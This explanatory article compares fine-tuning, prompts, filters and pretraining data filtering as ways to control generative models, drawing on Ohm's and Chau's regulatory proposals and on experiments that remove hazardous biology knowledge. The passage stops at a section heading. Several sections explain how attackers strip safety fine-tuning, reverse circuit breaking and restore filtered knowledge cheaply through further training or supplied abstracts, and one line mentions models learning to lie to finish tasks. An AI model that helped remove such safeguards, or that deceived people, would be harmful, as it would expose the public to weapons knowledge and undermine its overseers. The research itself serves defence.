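# Fine-tuning as a tool for controlling the content and behaviour of generative models

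## How a generative model is made and where its behaviour can be changed

Fine-tuning is further training that a developer gives a generative model after its first and largest round of training. A generative model is a program that produces text, images or video, such as the language model that produces ChatGPT's text or the image model Stable Diffusion. The model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, the billions of numbers inside it that training adjusts. Fine-tuning adjusts them again, usually on far fewer examples, to make the model answer politely, refuse to help with a crime or draw in a particular style, for example.

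In *Focusing on Fine-Tuning*, the legal scholar Paul Ohm (2024) sorts the ways developers can change a model's behaviour into four stages. He argues that courts and regulators should focus mostly on the second stage, fine-tuning.

| Stage | What changes | How long the change lasts | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | All the weights, starting from random values | It stays in the weights unless later training alters it | A few very rich companies and states |
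| Fine-tuning | Some or all of the weights, or a small set of extra ones | The same | Anyone with access to the model, some data and some skill |
| Instructions in the prompt | Only the text that goes into the model | One conversation, or as long as an operator keeps a standing instruction in place | Any user; for standing instructions, whoever runs the service |
| Filters | Only the software around the model | As long as the model runs inside that software | Whoever runs the service |

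The running example here is a user who asks a model, "I have high blood pressure. Can I take ibuprofen for my back?" A sensible answer would explain that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and weaken some of the drugs that treat it. Whether the user gets that answer, a worse one or a refusal depends on choices made at every stage of the model's development.

### Pretraining

During pretraining, the developer runs text through the model, often trillions of tokens according to *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026). A token is a word or a piece of one. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training software adjusts the weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable. The model learns grammar, facts and how to write code through this one process.

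The result is a base model, which is awkward to talk to. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a base model from Meta, continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then went on to mention Jeb Bush, John McCain, a law on internet gambling and the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, a fine-tuned model built on Llama 3.1, answered in two sentences and stopped. A base model might respond to the ibuprofen question with an answer or with three more questions of the kind people post on a health forum, because both are plausible continuations.

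At this stage, the developer can change the training text. Without pages about medicine, the model would contain little information about ibuprofen. If it were trained on textbooks and no forum gossip, its continuations would tend to read like textbook prose. The effects of these choices, good or bad, are present in every copy of the model, even if the recipient has none of the original text. Very few organisations can make these choices, because pretraining a large model costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more, according to Ohm's figures.

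### What counts as fine-tuning

"Fine-tuning" here has Ohm's broad meaning of any training that changes the weights once the base model exists. Katherine Lee, A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann divide the making of generative AI into eight stages and treat alignment (bringing a model into line with the values its makers want) as a stage of its own. Ohm instead regards alignment as a goal, which developers pursue mostly through fine-tuning.

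In mid-training, developers train the model on selected or synthetic documents before they teach it to hold a conversation. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines this as a distinct stage, while Lambert counts it as part of "post-training", the industry's usual term for everything after the main training run. The disagreement is mostly about labels, but a law that put duties on "fine-tuning" would have to specify whether the term includes mid-training.

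Who can fine-tune a model depends on the company that pretrained it. If the company publishes the weights, as Meta did with its LLaMA models, anyone who downloads them can fine-tune the model. Otherwise, outsiders can fine-tune it only through whatever service the company sells. Either way, the result is a complete model, and whoever fine-tuned it can run it, share it where the terms allow, or fine-tune it again.

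### Supervised fine-tuning

The simplest method is imitation. The developer collects inputs and pairs each with the output the model should give. In the running example, the developer might pair the user's question with this answer: "Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and can interfere with some blood pressure drugs. Check with a pharmacist before you take it, and say what you already take." A pair can also teach refusal. Google's guide for developers who use its Gemma models includes a request for a script to text 250,000 people an offer of fentanyl, paired with a reply that declines and explains why.

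Training then makes the desired answer more probable. Write *x* for the input and *y* for the desired answer, which has *T* tokens. The loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here θ is the model's weights, and the term inside the logarithm is the probability the model gives to token number *t* of the answer, given the input and all the answer's earlier tokens. For example, if a three-token answer has token probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, the probability of the whole answer is their product, 0.1, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of 0.1, about 2.3. If training raises the last probability from 0.25 to 0.5, the loss drops to about 1.6.

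Pretraining uses the same formula, and the differences Lambert lists are practical. In supervised fine-tuning, the tokens of the user's question do not count towards the loss, so the model learns to produce answers rather than predict what users type. The adjustments are also smaller. For OLMo 2, an openly documented model, the peak learning rate, which sets their size, was thirty times lower in supervised fine-tuning than in pretraining.

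Fine-tuning has a subtle effect on the inside of a model. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, trained copies of a small Google model on separate tasks, including refusing harmful requests, and compared each copy's internal activity with the original's. Similarity stayed at 0.96 or above, on a scale where 1 means an identical direction. When Chopra broke the same activity down into finer features, similarity fell as low as 0.56 in a late layer. This lower figure could overstate the change, because the tool that picks out those features came from the original model and may fit an altered one badly.

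### Reinforcement learning

In imitation training, the loss does not identify which answers the model should avoid. Reinforcement learning provides this information by scoring answers the model writes itself. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, divide methods mainly by whether the model learns from outside examples or from its own outputs. Outside examples can show a model behaviour it would rarely produce unaided, whereas training on its own outputs corrects the mistakes it actually makes.

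Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described OpenAI's recipe, the best known, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They first used supervised learning to fine-tune GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts. For each of another 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked four to nine of the model's answers from best to worst. The researchers used these rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a single score. The difference between two scores represents the probability that a contractor would prefer one answer to the other. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a one-point lead means about a 73% chance. Finally, the language model answered 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and training made high-scoring answers more likely.

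In symbols, with π for the model in training and π_ref for a frozen copy of the model at the start, the aim is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\left[\, r(x,y)\,\right] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\right)$$

The first part is the average score *r* of the model's answers. The second is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. It is based on the natural logarithm of how many times as likely each answer has become, averaged over the model's own answers. For an answer that is now ten times as likely, the logarithm is 2.3. The average is multiplied by β, and a large β keeps the model close to where it began. Developers include the penalty because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and a language model trained to maximise the score without it will produce badly written answers that still score well.

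The model's behaviour depends heavily on the criteria people use to rank its answers. When helpfulness and safety conflicted, Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness to the user first in training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in their final evaluations. People ranking answers to the ibuprofen question would probably prefer a full answer under the training criteria and a more guarded one under the evaluation criteria. The score can also come from another model that judges the answers against written principles or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check that marks them right or wrong.

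### Preference training

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, skips the reward model. It needs only pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Google gives such a pair for a user who wants a program that works out the lethal dose of any ingredient. The preferred reply refuses, explains the danger and points to a medical professional. The rejected one also declines to name an ingredient, but then asks which type the user is interested in. With *y_c* for the chosen answer and *y_r* for the rejected one, the loss is

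$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The loss falls as the chosen answer gains ground on the rejected one, measured from the starting model. Only the gap counts. As Lambert notes, both answers often become less likely, the rejected one more so, and what the model will then say in their place is not obvious.

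Leading developers combine all these methods. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, went through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and then another round of each. Some developers now train several specialist models from one starting model, then train a final model to reproduce what the specialists do. There were nine specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. The fine-tuning stage can therefore consist of a dozen training runs with different aims.

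### Adapters

Fine-tuning need not touch the original weights. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains while the rest stay frozen. The most common kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). A model stores most of its weights in large grids of numbers, or matrices. LoRA leaves such a matrix, *W₀*, as it is and adds the product of two thin ones:

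$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If *W₀* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows, together they hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. *B* starts at zero, so the model behaves as before until training begins. For GPT-3, this method shrank the file that records the result of fine-tuning from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

A file that small is easy to share, and people post many ready-made adapters on sites such as Civitai and Hugging Face. An adapter is also easy to remove. Hu and colleagues point out that subtracting *BA* restores the original weights, so an operator can swap one adapter for another on a running model. A clinic could load an adapter trained on cautious medical answers, and anyone in control of the machine could unload it. If the developer merges the adapter into the weights and releases only the sum, an outsider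 cannot remove it as easily.

### Image and video models

Many image and video generators are diffusion models, which learn by removing noise. The training software takes a clean picture *x₀* and mixes it with random noise ε in proportions that range from almost all picture to almost all noise: $x_k = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\,\varepsilon$, where $\bar\alpha_k$ sets how much of the picture survives at noise level *k*. The model is given the mixture and estimates the noise. Its loss is the squared difference between the estimate and the actual noise, a training method that became standard with *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020). To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided at each step by the user's text. A video model does the same for a sequence of frames. The fine-tuning methods also work on diffusion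 models, with small changes. Supervised fine-tuning keeps the squared-error loss but uses new pictures and captions. Adapters work because these networks also consist largely of matrices. A developer can also generate many pictures with the model, use a reward model to select the best, and train on those.

### Instructions in the prompt

A prompt changes the model's input but not its weights. The user with the bad back could add "explain it simply" or "assume I have no doctor", and the answer would change only in that conversation. The firm that runs the service can make a longer-lasting change with a system prompt, a standing instruction that its software places before every user's input. The firm might instruct the model to give general information about medicines, never to name a dose, and to suggest a pharmacist. This instruction applies to every user until the firm edits it.

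System prompts depend on earlier fine-tuning. As Lambert explains, the software joins the system prompt and the user's message into one sequence of tokens, with special markers showing where each begins. The markers work only because the model was fine-tuned on examples with the same layout. The user's text therefore enters the same sequence as the operator's, and Google warns that prompts usually give less robust control than tuning and are more vulnerable to hostile inputs.

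### Filters

A filter is separate software, often itself a model, that sits between the user and the generative model. An input filter checks the request. It could recognise a question about medicines and return a pharmacist's telephone number without passing the question to the main model. An output filter checks the answer and could block any reply that contains a dose. Ohm thinks filters can come closer to foolproof than the other methods when the rule is narrow, such as never printing a certain person's name, though he adds that nicknames and descriptions will get through.

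Only the operator of a service can install a filter, and it applies to everyone who uses that service. Because the filter is separate from the model, a hospital that downloaded an open-weight model would have to add any filters itself, but it would still get whatever caution about ibuprofen the model's developer had trained into the weights.

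## The argument for fine-tuning as the main point of control

A change made by fine-tuning stays with the model wherever it is used, which is one reason Ohm prefers fine-tuning to prompts and filters. He argues that courts and regulators should look to fine-tuning first for most problems with generative AI. *Towards a Sane Compromise on AI*, a series in the newsletter From the New World, goes further and proposes that lawmakers apply every rule about what AI models may produce at a single point, the end of fine-tuning.

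Brian Chau writes the newsletter. Sidestack, a newsletter directory, describes Chau as a former mathematician and machine learning engineer who directs a group called Alliance for the Future. The series probably dates from 2024. It mentions Llama 3, which Meta released that April, and treats President Biden's executive order on AI as current policy. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

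### Matching the goal to the stage

Ohm starts from transfer learning, the practice of training one general model and adapting it to many tasks. Developers try to keep the base model general because specialising it would limit its later uses. Anyone who wants to change a model's behaviour should therefore ask how fundamental the behaviour is.

Representing human language is fundamental, so developers have to teach it in pretraining. Ohm thinks a few political goals might be as basic. The Chinese government has complained that Chinese companies' models lean towards the West and democracy. If they do, and the cause is the large amount of English text in their training data, the best fix may be to pretrain on more Chinese text and less English. At the other extreme, stopping a model from defaming one person or copying one artist's style is far too narrow a goal for pretraining.

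Most of what worries lawmakers, such as rude or racist output, lies somewhere in between. A developer could try to deal with these problems at either stage, but Ohm argues that fine-tuning is usually better.

One reason to control a model through fine-tuning is that it may need far fewer examples than pretraining. To make a model polite through pretraining, a developer would have to find and remove the rude passages from millions or billions of texts. A few thousand labelled examples, or even a few hundred, might be enough for fine-tuning, because the model already represents language in detail and only has to learn one more thing. Ohm cites an OpenAI experiment that used 80 handwritten questions and answers.

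Cleaning the training text also misses some unwanted pages and deletes some harmless ones. Suppose a developer has a billion web pages, of which 1% are rude, and software that catches 90% of the rude pages and wrongly flags 1% of the polite ones. The software would remove 9 million rude pages, miss another million, and remove 9.9 million polite ones, so more than half of the deleted pages would be harmless.

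Ohm's real-world example is C4, a dataset Google made from an archive of the web. Google removed every page containing a term from a list of "dirty, naughty, obscene" words, which the picture agency Shutterstock originally compiled to keep offensive suggestions out of its search box. The list included "gay sex", and the deleted pages were disproportionately about LGBTQ topics. Ohm doubts that the deletions made models trained on C4 much less offensive, and thinks they may have made those models less useful for some later applications. However, C4's filter is easy to criticise because a list of forbidden words cannot distinguish a sex education page from pornography. Software that assesses the whole page would make fewer of these mistakes.

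The remaining reason is that pretraining is a single run that takes months and costs too much to repeat. If the model is still rude at the end, the company will have to fix that in fine-tuning anyway.

A developer can fine-tune a model many times. They might train it to answer questions, then to hold a conversation, then to talk to children, and test it after each round to see whether the change worked and whether it broke anything else. Ohm wants lawyers to stop assuming that retraining a model is unacceptably expensive for a company.

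This argument departs from earlier legal writing on bias, which often focused on the training data under the motto "garbage in, garbage out". Ohm is less sure about bias than about other issues. The studies he cites conflict, and one line of research even suggests keeping biased text in pretraining so that fine-tuning has a clear target. He concludes that it is too early to say which stage is better for reducing bias, and that developers will probably need both.

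### What courts and regulators can reach

Suppose a chatbot keeps falsely telling people that a surgeon lost her licence for malpractice, and she sues. By the time a judge hears the case, pretraining is long over. The judge could order the company to pretrain the model again without the text that led to the error, but that would be very expensive and could alter everything else the model does. Fine-tuning the model would be a much smaller intervention. If the chatbot repeats the claim a month later, the judge can order more fine-tuning.

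This is roughly what Ohm means by the "vantage point" of legal institutions. Laws, regulations and injunctions mostly take effect after pretraining and before the user types a prompt. He also thinks judges should prefer the smaller remedy, because they rarely know what else a large change would disturb.

Legislatures usually regulate the effects of finished technologies. When they do regulate design, they tend to state principles, as the EU did in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) by requiring "data protection by design and by default". Ohm expects AI laws to demand models that are fair, unbiased or truthful, but doubts that such requirements would oblige a developer to do anything in particular during pretraining.

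They wouldn't tell a developer which examples to write for fine-tuning either. Fine-tuning does add the chance to test the result and try again, so Ohm's argument works best where the regulator and the company can agree on a test. That is fairly easy for the surgeon, since a tester can ask the model about her in a few hundred different ways and count the false answers, but much harder for fairness.

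A filter could also handle the surgeon's case, as Ohm's own example of a blocked name suggests, and he says policymakers may find filters an especially important target. He objects that anyone with the model's file can run it without the filter. This matters little when a company keeps the weights to itself, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. It matters a great deal for open-weight models, but anyone who downloads one can also fine-tune it again. Fine-tuning's advantage over filters therefore depends on how hard it is to undo with further training.

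Ohm also considers whether the stages will last long enough to base policy on. He guesses that they will last more than one year and fewer than twenty. The EU took a little over three years to get its AI Act from proposal to adoption. His main reason for thinking the stages will last is that a company pays for general abilities once, and then it and others can adapt the result cheaply. More than two years after the essay, the basic division has held, although mid-training has blurred the border between pretraining and fine-tuning.

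### The limits Ohm admits

Some legal claims are about training itself. Copyright owners have sued AI companies for copying their work into training data without permission, and plaintiffs in Europe have argued that companies reused personal data for a purpose nobody had agreed to. If a court finds that the copying was illegal, fine-tuning the model afterwards is no remedy, because the company has already broken the law. Ohm treats complaints about outputs differently. If a newspaper objects both that a developer copied its articles and that the model reproduces them for users, fine-tuning could help with the second complaint.

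Fine-tuning also has side effects, which nobody can reliably predict or easily measure. Training a model to stop defaming someone might make it worse at some kinds of mathematics, better at translating French, or slightly more racist. Ohm first claims that policymakers can act "surgically" at this stage, but later writes that the state of the art does not permit surgical changes. His first claim is still defensible as a comparison, since fine-tuning may have smaller side effects than changing pretraining, even if they are larger than a judge would want.

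People look for ways around each new restriction, the developer fine-tunes again, and the cycle repeats. A fix may also work in testing but fail with real users, or work most of the time and fail at random. How much these failures matter depends on the harm. If fine-tuning stops 99% of a chatbot's rude replies, it has dealt with nearly all of the problem. But if it stops 99% of attempts to get instructions for a biological weapon, someone who makes 100 attempts, each with an independent 1% chance of success, has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

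Finally, Ohm warns that a law that leaves pretraining mostly alone may entrench the few companies that can afford it. These companies also decide who can fine-tune their models, so outsiders may need their permission to use fine-tuning as a point of control.

### The single point of intervention

Chau's series instead starts from the premise that politicians will regulate AI content whether or not this is wise. The aim is to let them do so with as little damage as possible to research and business. The opening part, in From the New World, therefore separates "research" questions, which are roughly about how to build capable models, from "values" questions, which are about what those models should be allowed to produce. Chau takes no position on how lawmakers should answer the values questions, only on where the answers should apply.

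The content that Chau has in mind includes, but is not limited to:

- dangers from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and materials
- breaches of privacy and misuse of personal data
- medical information
- fraud, including pretending to be someone else
- false or misleading claims
- harm to users' mental health
- threatening messages
- discrimination by race, sex, sexual orientation and other traits that the law protects

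The line between research and values is easy to draw in some cases but not in others. Whether a model has learned that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure is a research matter, while whether it should give a patient this information or just refer them to a pharmacist is a question of values. But if the model's output describes ibuprofen as perfectly safe with blood pressure drugs, this is a harm under "medical information", and its cause may be that the model never learned the facts properly. Teaching it the facts is work on capability, which is supposed to be on the protected side of the line.

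Weapons raise the opposite difficulty because the capability itself is dangerous, and training a model to refuse may leave the knowledge in place. Separating capability from behaviour still makes sense for tone or political opinion, where two equally capable models can behave quite differently.

In the fourth part of the From the New World series, Chau gives three reasons for choosing fine-tuning. It can deal with virtually everything on the list. It costs little, with examples ranging from a few cents to a few hundred dollars. It also comes late in development, so a rule applied there doesn't interfere with earlier work. Chau argues that the earlier a rule applies, the more research has to be built around it, and the more innovation a country is likely to lose.

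These are good reasons to prefer fine-tuning to pretraining, but much weaker reasons to prefer it to a filter, which can also be cheap and cover a wide range of content, and is applied even later. To justify choosing fine-tuning over filters, Chau needs something like Ohm's argument that filters are too easy to remove.

The location of the single point is also unclear. The third part of the series puts it just before a company distributes a product to users, on the grounds that harms increase there and most of the research is finished. But its list of production stages puts prompt engineering and the software around the model between fine-tuning and distribution. A rule about the finished product would apply after all these stages, so a company could meet it with a system prompt or a filter without fine-tuning anything. A rule about fine-tuning would apply earlier and miss whatever the company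 added afterwards.

### The comparison with environmental review

Chau explains the need for a single point of control by comparing AI policy with environmental law, in From the New World's *Towards a Sane Compromise on AI Part 3*. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. Chau quotes a report on the law's problems. Each agency has its own procedures, list of exemptions and staff, and succeeds under the law by producing thorough documents, whether or not the environment benefits. The inconsistency delays solar panels and wind turbines, which environmentalists presumably support. Similarly, states handle most air pollution permits, but under plans that the federal Environmental Protection Agency must approve.

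Chau expected the Biden order to repeat this pattern, with several agencies issuing directives that overlapped or conflicted. Making an AI product can involve separate suppliers of chips, infrastructure, data, base models, fine-tuning and distribution. If regulators put duties on each of them for the same goal, the industry pays to comply several times over. Chau thinks this would hurt small firms most and waste regulators' resources too. With a single point of control, lawmakers and developers could more easily see what the rules are and work out why they had failed. The final part in From the New World adds that the arrangement would protect academic freedom and basic research. A university could presumably pretrain and study a model without having to meet any content rules until it released something.

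The analogy supports part of this, since NEPA is a good example of how procedure can defeat a law's purpose. But the trouble Chau describes comes from having many rule-makers, and a single point of intervention would not reduce their number. Ten agencies could still write ten incompatible rules about fine-tuning. NEPA review already happens at roughly one point in a project's life, just before approval, and projects are still delayed.

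Reducing the number of rule-makers is a more direct remedy for conflicts between them. Alliance for the Future's *Why We Signed the Coalition Letter on Federal AI Preemption* supports a similar approach, asking Congress to consider temporarily overriding certain state AI laws because they overlap and sometimes conflict. This is a separate decision from which stages to regulate. Congress could override those laws and still regulate several stages, or it could confine all the rules to fine-tuning and leave fifty states to write them.

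### Where the two proposals part

Ohm offers judges and lawmakers a rule of thumb. He qualifies his claims with "most" and "many", lists exceptions, and leaves room for filters. Chau wants a boundary, with all legislators and regulators acting through fine-tuning "to the extent that it is possible". That qualification is the only flexibility in the scheme. If fine-tuning controlled one type of content poorly, Ohm could direct regulators to another stage, while Chau would have to give up on a single point of control for that content or accept the harm.

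Ohm and Chau also disagree about correcting political slant. Ohm suggests that a broad pro-Western slant might need a change to the pretraining data. Chau treats political slant as the best demonstration of what fine-tuning can do, and argues that because some leading models test as neutral, any bias from the training data must be insignificant or trivial to correct. This doesn't follow, because the tests show that some developers achieved neutrality but not how they did it or how much effort it took. Chau also relies on the OpenAI experiment with a small set of handwritten examples that Ohm cites, so their similar conclusions are weaker evidence than they might seem.

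Chau and Ohm make nearly opposite predictions about competition. Chau expects rules at several stages to protect the big companies from new rivals, while Ohm fears that leaving pretraining unregulated will protect them. If a start-up builds a medical chatbot on one of Meta's open-weight models, it is the last to fine-tune the model before patients use it, so Chau's rule would make it responsible for the answer about ibuprofen. Meta would have no duty covering pretraining, even though the model may have learned false information about the drug at that stage. Chau acknowledges that regulating the late stage spares companies earlier in the pipeline, but according to Ohm, the companies that pretrain the largest models are the richest in the industry. Small firms would benefit from Chau's rule if the single duty it places on them costs less than several duties spread along the chain.

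Some policy writers do not look for a single best stage at which to regulate AI. LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) weighs the advantages and limits of regulating each actor involved, from chip manufacturers to end users. Its six categories of harm include economic harm and inequality from automation, which Chau's list leaves out. The omission follows from a focus on content, since an employer can replace its staff with a model whose output is polite and truthful. Fine-tuning can "cover virtually all issues" only if those issues are limited to content.

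### What each argument needs to be true

Both arguments depend on claims about how models behave and how firms and regulators work. The table lists these claims separately because Chau's argument usually requires a stronger version of them than Ohm's does.

| Claim | What Ohm needs | What Chau needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning changes the behaviour | It does this better than a change to pretraining, for most goals | It works on everything on the content list, including weapons |
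| Little else changes | Side effects are smaller than those of changing pretraining | Scientific and commercial uses lose almost nothing |
| The change lasts | It is harder to undo than a prompt or a filter | It holds after distribution, where no other content rule applies |
| The method works beyond text | It works for image models | It works for image and video models |
| It is cheap | It costs less than pretraining again, even with expert-labelled data and repeated rounds | It also costs less than the other options, including for small firms |
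| A rule can aim at it | Courts and regulators can describe the behaviour, test for it and order another round | They can also say where fine-tuning ends and who is responsible at that point |
| Other stages need few rules | Pretraining needs few, apart from the broadest goals and claims about copyright and personal data | No other stage needs any rule about content |

A study can support one of these claims and undermine another. Evidence that a few hundred examples can make a model polite suggests that fine-tuning is cheap and powerful, but it is also a reason to doubt that the effects last, because a few hundred different examples might make the model rude again. Side effects can also raise the cost. A developer who trains harder to block the last few bad answers may also block good ones, and then has to pay for more examples and testing to restore them.

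Rules aimed at fine-tuning face a difficulty that better training methods would not remove. Venkatasubramanian (2025) argues that general-purpose AI is a poor target for regulation because it is general and adaptable. For example, a rule might require every model to send questions about drug interactions to a pharmacist. That could be sensible for a public chatbot but useless in a hospital where the person asking is the pharmacist. A regulator could write different rules for different uses, and Chau's point of control, just before distribution, would at least be late enough for the company to know what the product is for. But even then, nobody knows what a general chatbot with millions of users, or a set of weights that anyone can download, will be used for.

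## The argument for shaping the training data first

The simplest argument for controlling a model through its training text is that a model needs no fine-tuning to stop it explaining how to grow a dangerous virus if it never learned how. Another argument is that fine-tuning may not undo habits the model has already picked up, such as lying when that would help it finish a task. By the time fine-tuning starts, a large model has trained on trillions of tokens, including plenty of fiction about computers that kill people, and fine-tuning is comparatively short. Experiments so far support the first argument better than the second.

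### Refusing and not knowing

Suppose someone asks two models how to make a virus spread more easily between people. One model learned the relevant virology in pretraining, and its developer fine-tuned it to decline such requests. The other model's developer removed the virology from the training text. That model might also decline, or it might try to help and produce confident nonsense. Neither model gives the user anything useful, so a tester who read only the replies would pass both.

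The two models behave differently once someone changes their weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, describes the view that safety fine-tuning often adds a "wrapper" that suppresses an ability without removing it. If that is right, an attacker who fine-tunes the first model only has to break the wrapper. The attacker would have to find the missing virology material and train the second model on it to get the same help.

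This is a problem for Chau's proposal to treat weapons as another kind of content. A rule applied at the end of fine-tuning works for a threatening message because the harm is in the message. With weapons, the harm depends on what people can get out of the model by any means, including further training. A rule about outputs would treat the two models alike. This might be acceptable if the company keeps the weights and decides who can fine-tune them, but with an open-weight model, the regulator would be approving a product whose hazardous knowledge any skilled user could recover. A better rule would be based on how much work it takes to recover that knowledge.

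### Removing hazardous biology

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested data filtering on several language models, each with 6.9 billion weights and trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. One model received unfiltered text. For the others, the researchers had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents related to biological weapons, then flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms. The strictest filter removed all the flagged documents, which made up 8% to 9% of the total. A milder filter used a classifier to check the flagged documents in the last 50 billion tokens and restored about half of them.

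The researchers tested the models on multiple-choice questions about facts related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in themselves. They had to discard many of the questions, because always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original set, where guessing would score 25%. In a harder format where the models could not compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on subjects outside biology did not fall.

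O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of text about the hazardous topics. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights), whereas safeguards added through fine-tuning usually fail within a few hundred.

Fine-tuning on unrelated text gave the clearest evidence that the filtered models lacked the hazardous knowledge. The researchers trained them on ordinary Wikipedia articles, and did the same with models that had undergone circuit breaking, a kind of fine-tuning that scrambles a model's internal activity when a hazardous topic comes up. The filtered models' scores did not change, but the circuit-broken models soon began to answer the hazardous questions correctly again, so the knowledge must still have been in their weights.

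Some companies already filter for this purpose. OpenAI removed harmful text, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, from the pretraining data of an open-weight model, according to documentation quoted by Fortune (2025). In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This cut the model's lead over random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities by a third, a much weaker result than O'Brien and colleagues obtained. Outsiders cannot easily find out which result is typical of commercial models. Stella Biderman, one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, told Fortune that private companies "are incredibly secretive" about pretraining.

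### How long the ignorance lasts

Ten thousand steps takes little computing power. The attacks in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two processors, and Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that someone who already had suitable text could reverse the filter for less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues expect obtaining the text to be the bigger obstacle. The harmless stand-in they used came from a project that cost more than $200,000, and dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. Filtering therefore offers more protection against an amateur than against a government laboratory that already has the documents.

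Filtering gives little protection when the missing data are easy to find. Maiwald and colleagues trained models on protein sequences, leaving viral proteins out of some of the training sets. Filtering made their largest model, with 3 billion weights, worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but not in other proteins. The effect also grew with model size, which is encouraging for filtering larger models. But fine-tuning on the missing virus families restored the largest model's ability to predict viral sequences for $47 to $79 of computing time.

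In *DETER*, the newest experiment of this kind, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make the recovery harder. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and removed the most medical fifth of their training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step on some of the removed text, adjusting the weights to make the actual next token less probable. They then measured how many tokens of medical papers an attacker would need to train the model on before it could predict such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered text.

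For models with about 1 billion weights, the attacker needed 100,000 tokens to undo filtering alone. When the researchers filtered the data and then used fine-tuning to erase the remaining medical knowledge, the attacker needed 150,000. Suppression during pretraining raised this to 2.09 million, about 20 times the number for filtering alone. In the smallest models, the advantage was only threefold. Suppression reduced the models' knowledge of biology, the closest subject that the researchers wanted to keep, somewhat more than filtering alone did, but far less than it reduced their knowledge of medicine.

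Even 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data. Filtering alone looks much weaker in *DETER* than in *Deep Ignorance*, where it held up against hundreds of millions of tokens. This is probably partly because the papers used different measures. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style, but it needs particular facts to answer questions about viruses. The models in *DETER* were also much smaller.

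### What filters get wrong

Ohm's criticism of the C4 word list, which removed harmless pages on LGBTQ topics, also applies to the strict filter in *Deep Ignorance*, another word list designed to remove too much rather than too little. The paper's own classifier labelled about half of the flagged documents it checked as acceptable, which suggests how much the filter over-removes.

A more precise method, described by Rathi and Radford (2026) in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, is to filter individual tokens instead of whole documents, which removes the unwanted ability with less damage to the others. A sex education page could then stay in the training set without the words that triggered the filter. But token filtering does not resolve what to do about knowledge with both good and bad uses. A vaccine researcher needs much of the virology that a weapons filter would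 remove. O'Brien and colleagues also acknowledge that their filter may have changed the models in ways that standard tests miss. In July 2026, Anthropic studied a possible compromise, which is to keep such knowledge in separate modules of the model that an operator can switch on or off. A company could then give the complete model to laboratories it had vetted, but would presumably have to leave the modules out of any weights it published.

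Users can also supply the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about hazardous biology and preceded each with a scientific abstract containing the answer. The filtered models did well on this open-book test. A model with a search tool could find such abstracts without the user's help, and models now routinely work as agents with web access. The researchers reply that if a search tool can find the information, so can the person using it. This is a good answer when the information is a single fact in one abstract, but it is less convincing when a capable model can gather scattered papers and explain how they fit together.

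Circuit breaking did better on the open-book test, because it interferes with the model's use of hazardous information, whatever its source. A model with both safeguards resisted more kinds of attack than a model with only one. None of the models withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstracts.

Ohm's last objection is that a developer cannot afford to pretrain again if the filter fails. This is a more serious problem when the filter removes too little than when it removes too much. A developer can train missing text back in about as cheaply as an attacker could. But if the filter missed something dangerous, the developer has to erase knowledge from a finished model, and the methods for doing that fail within a few hundred steps. Developers who worry about weapons therefore have a reason to filter too much, which is what Ohm criticises in C4. Mistakes are even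 harder to correct in an open-weight model, because the developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

### Teaching good habits early

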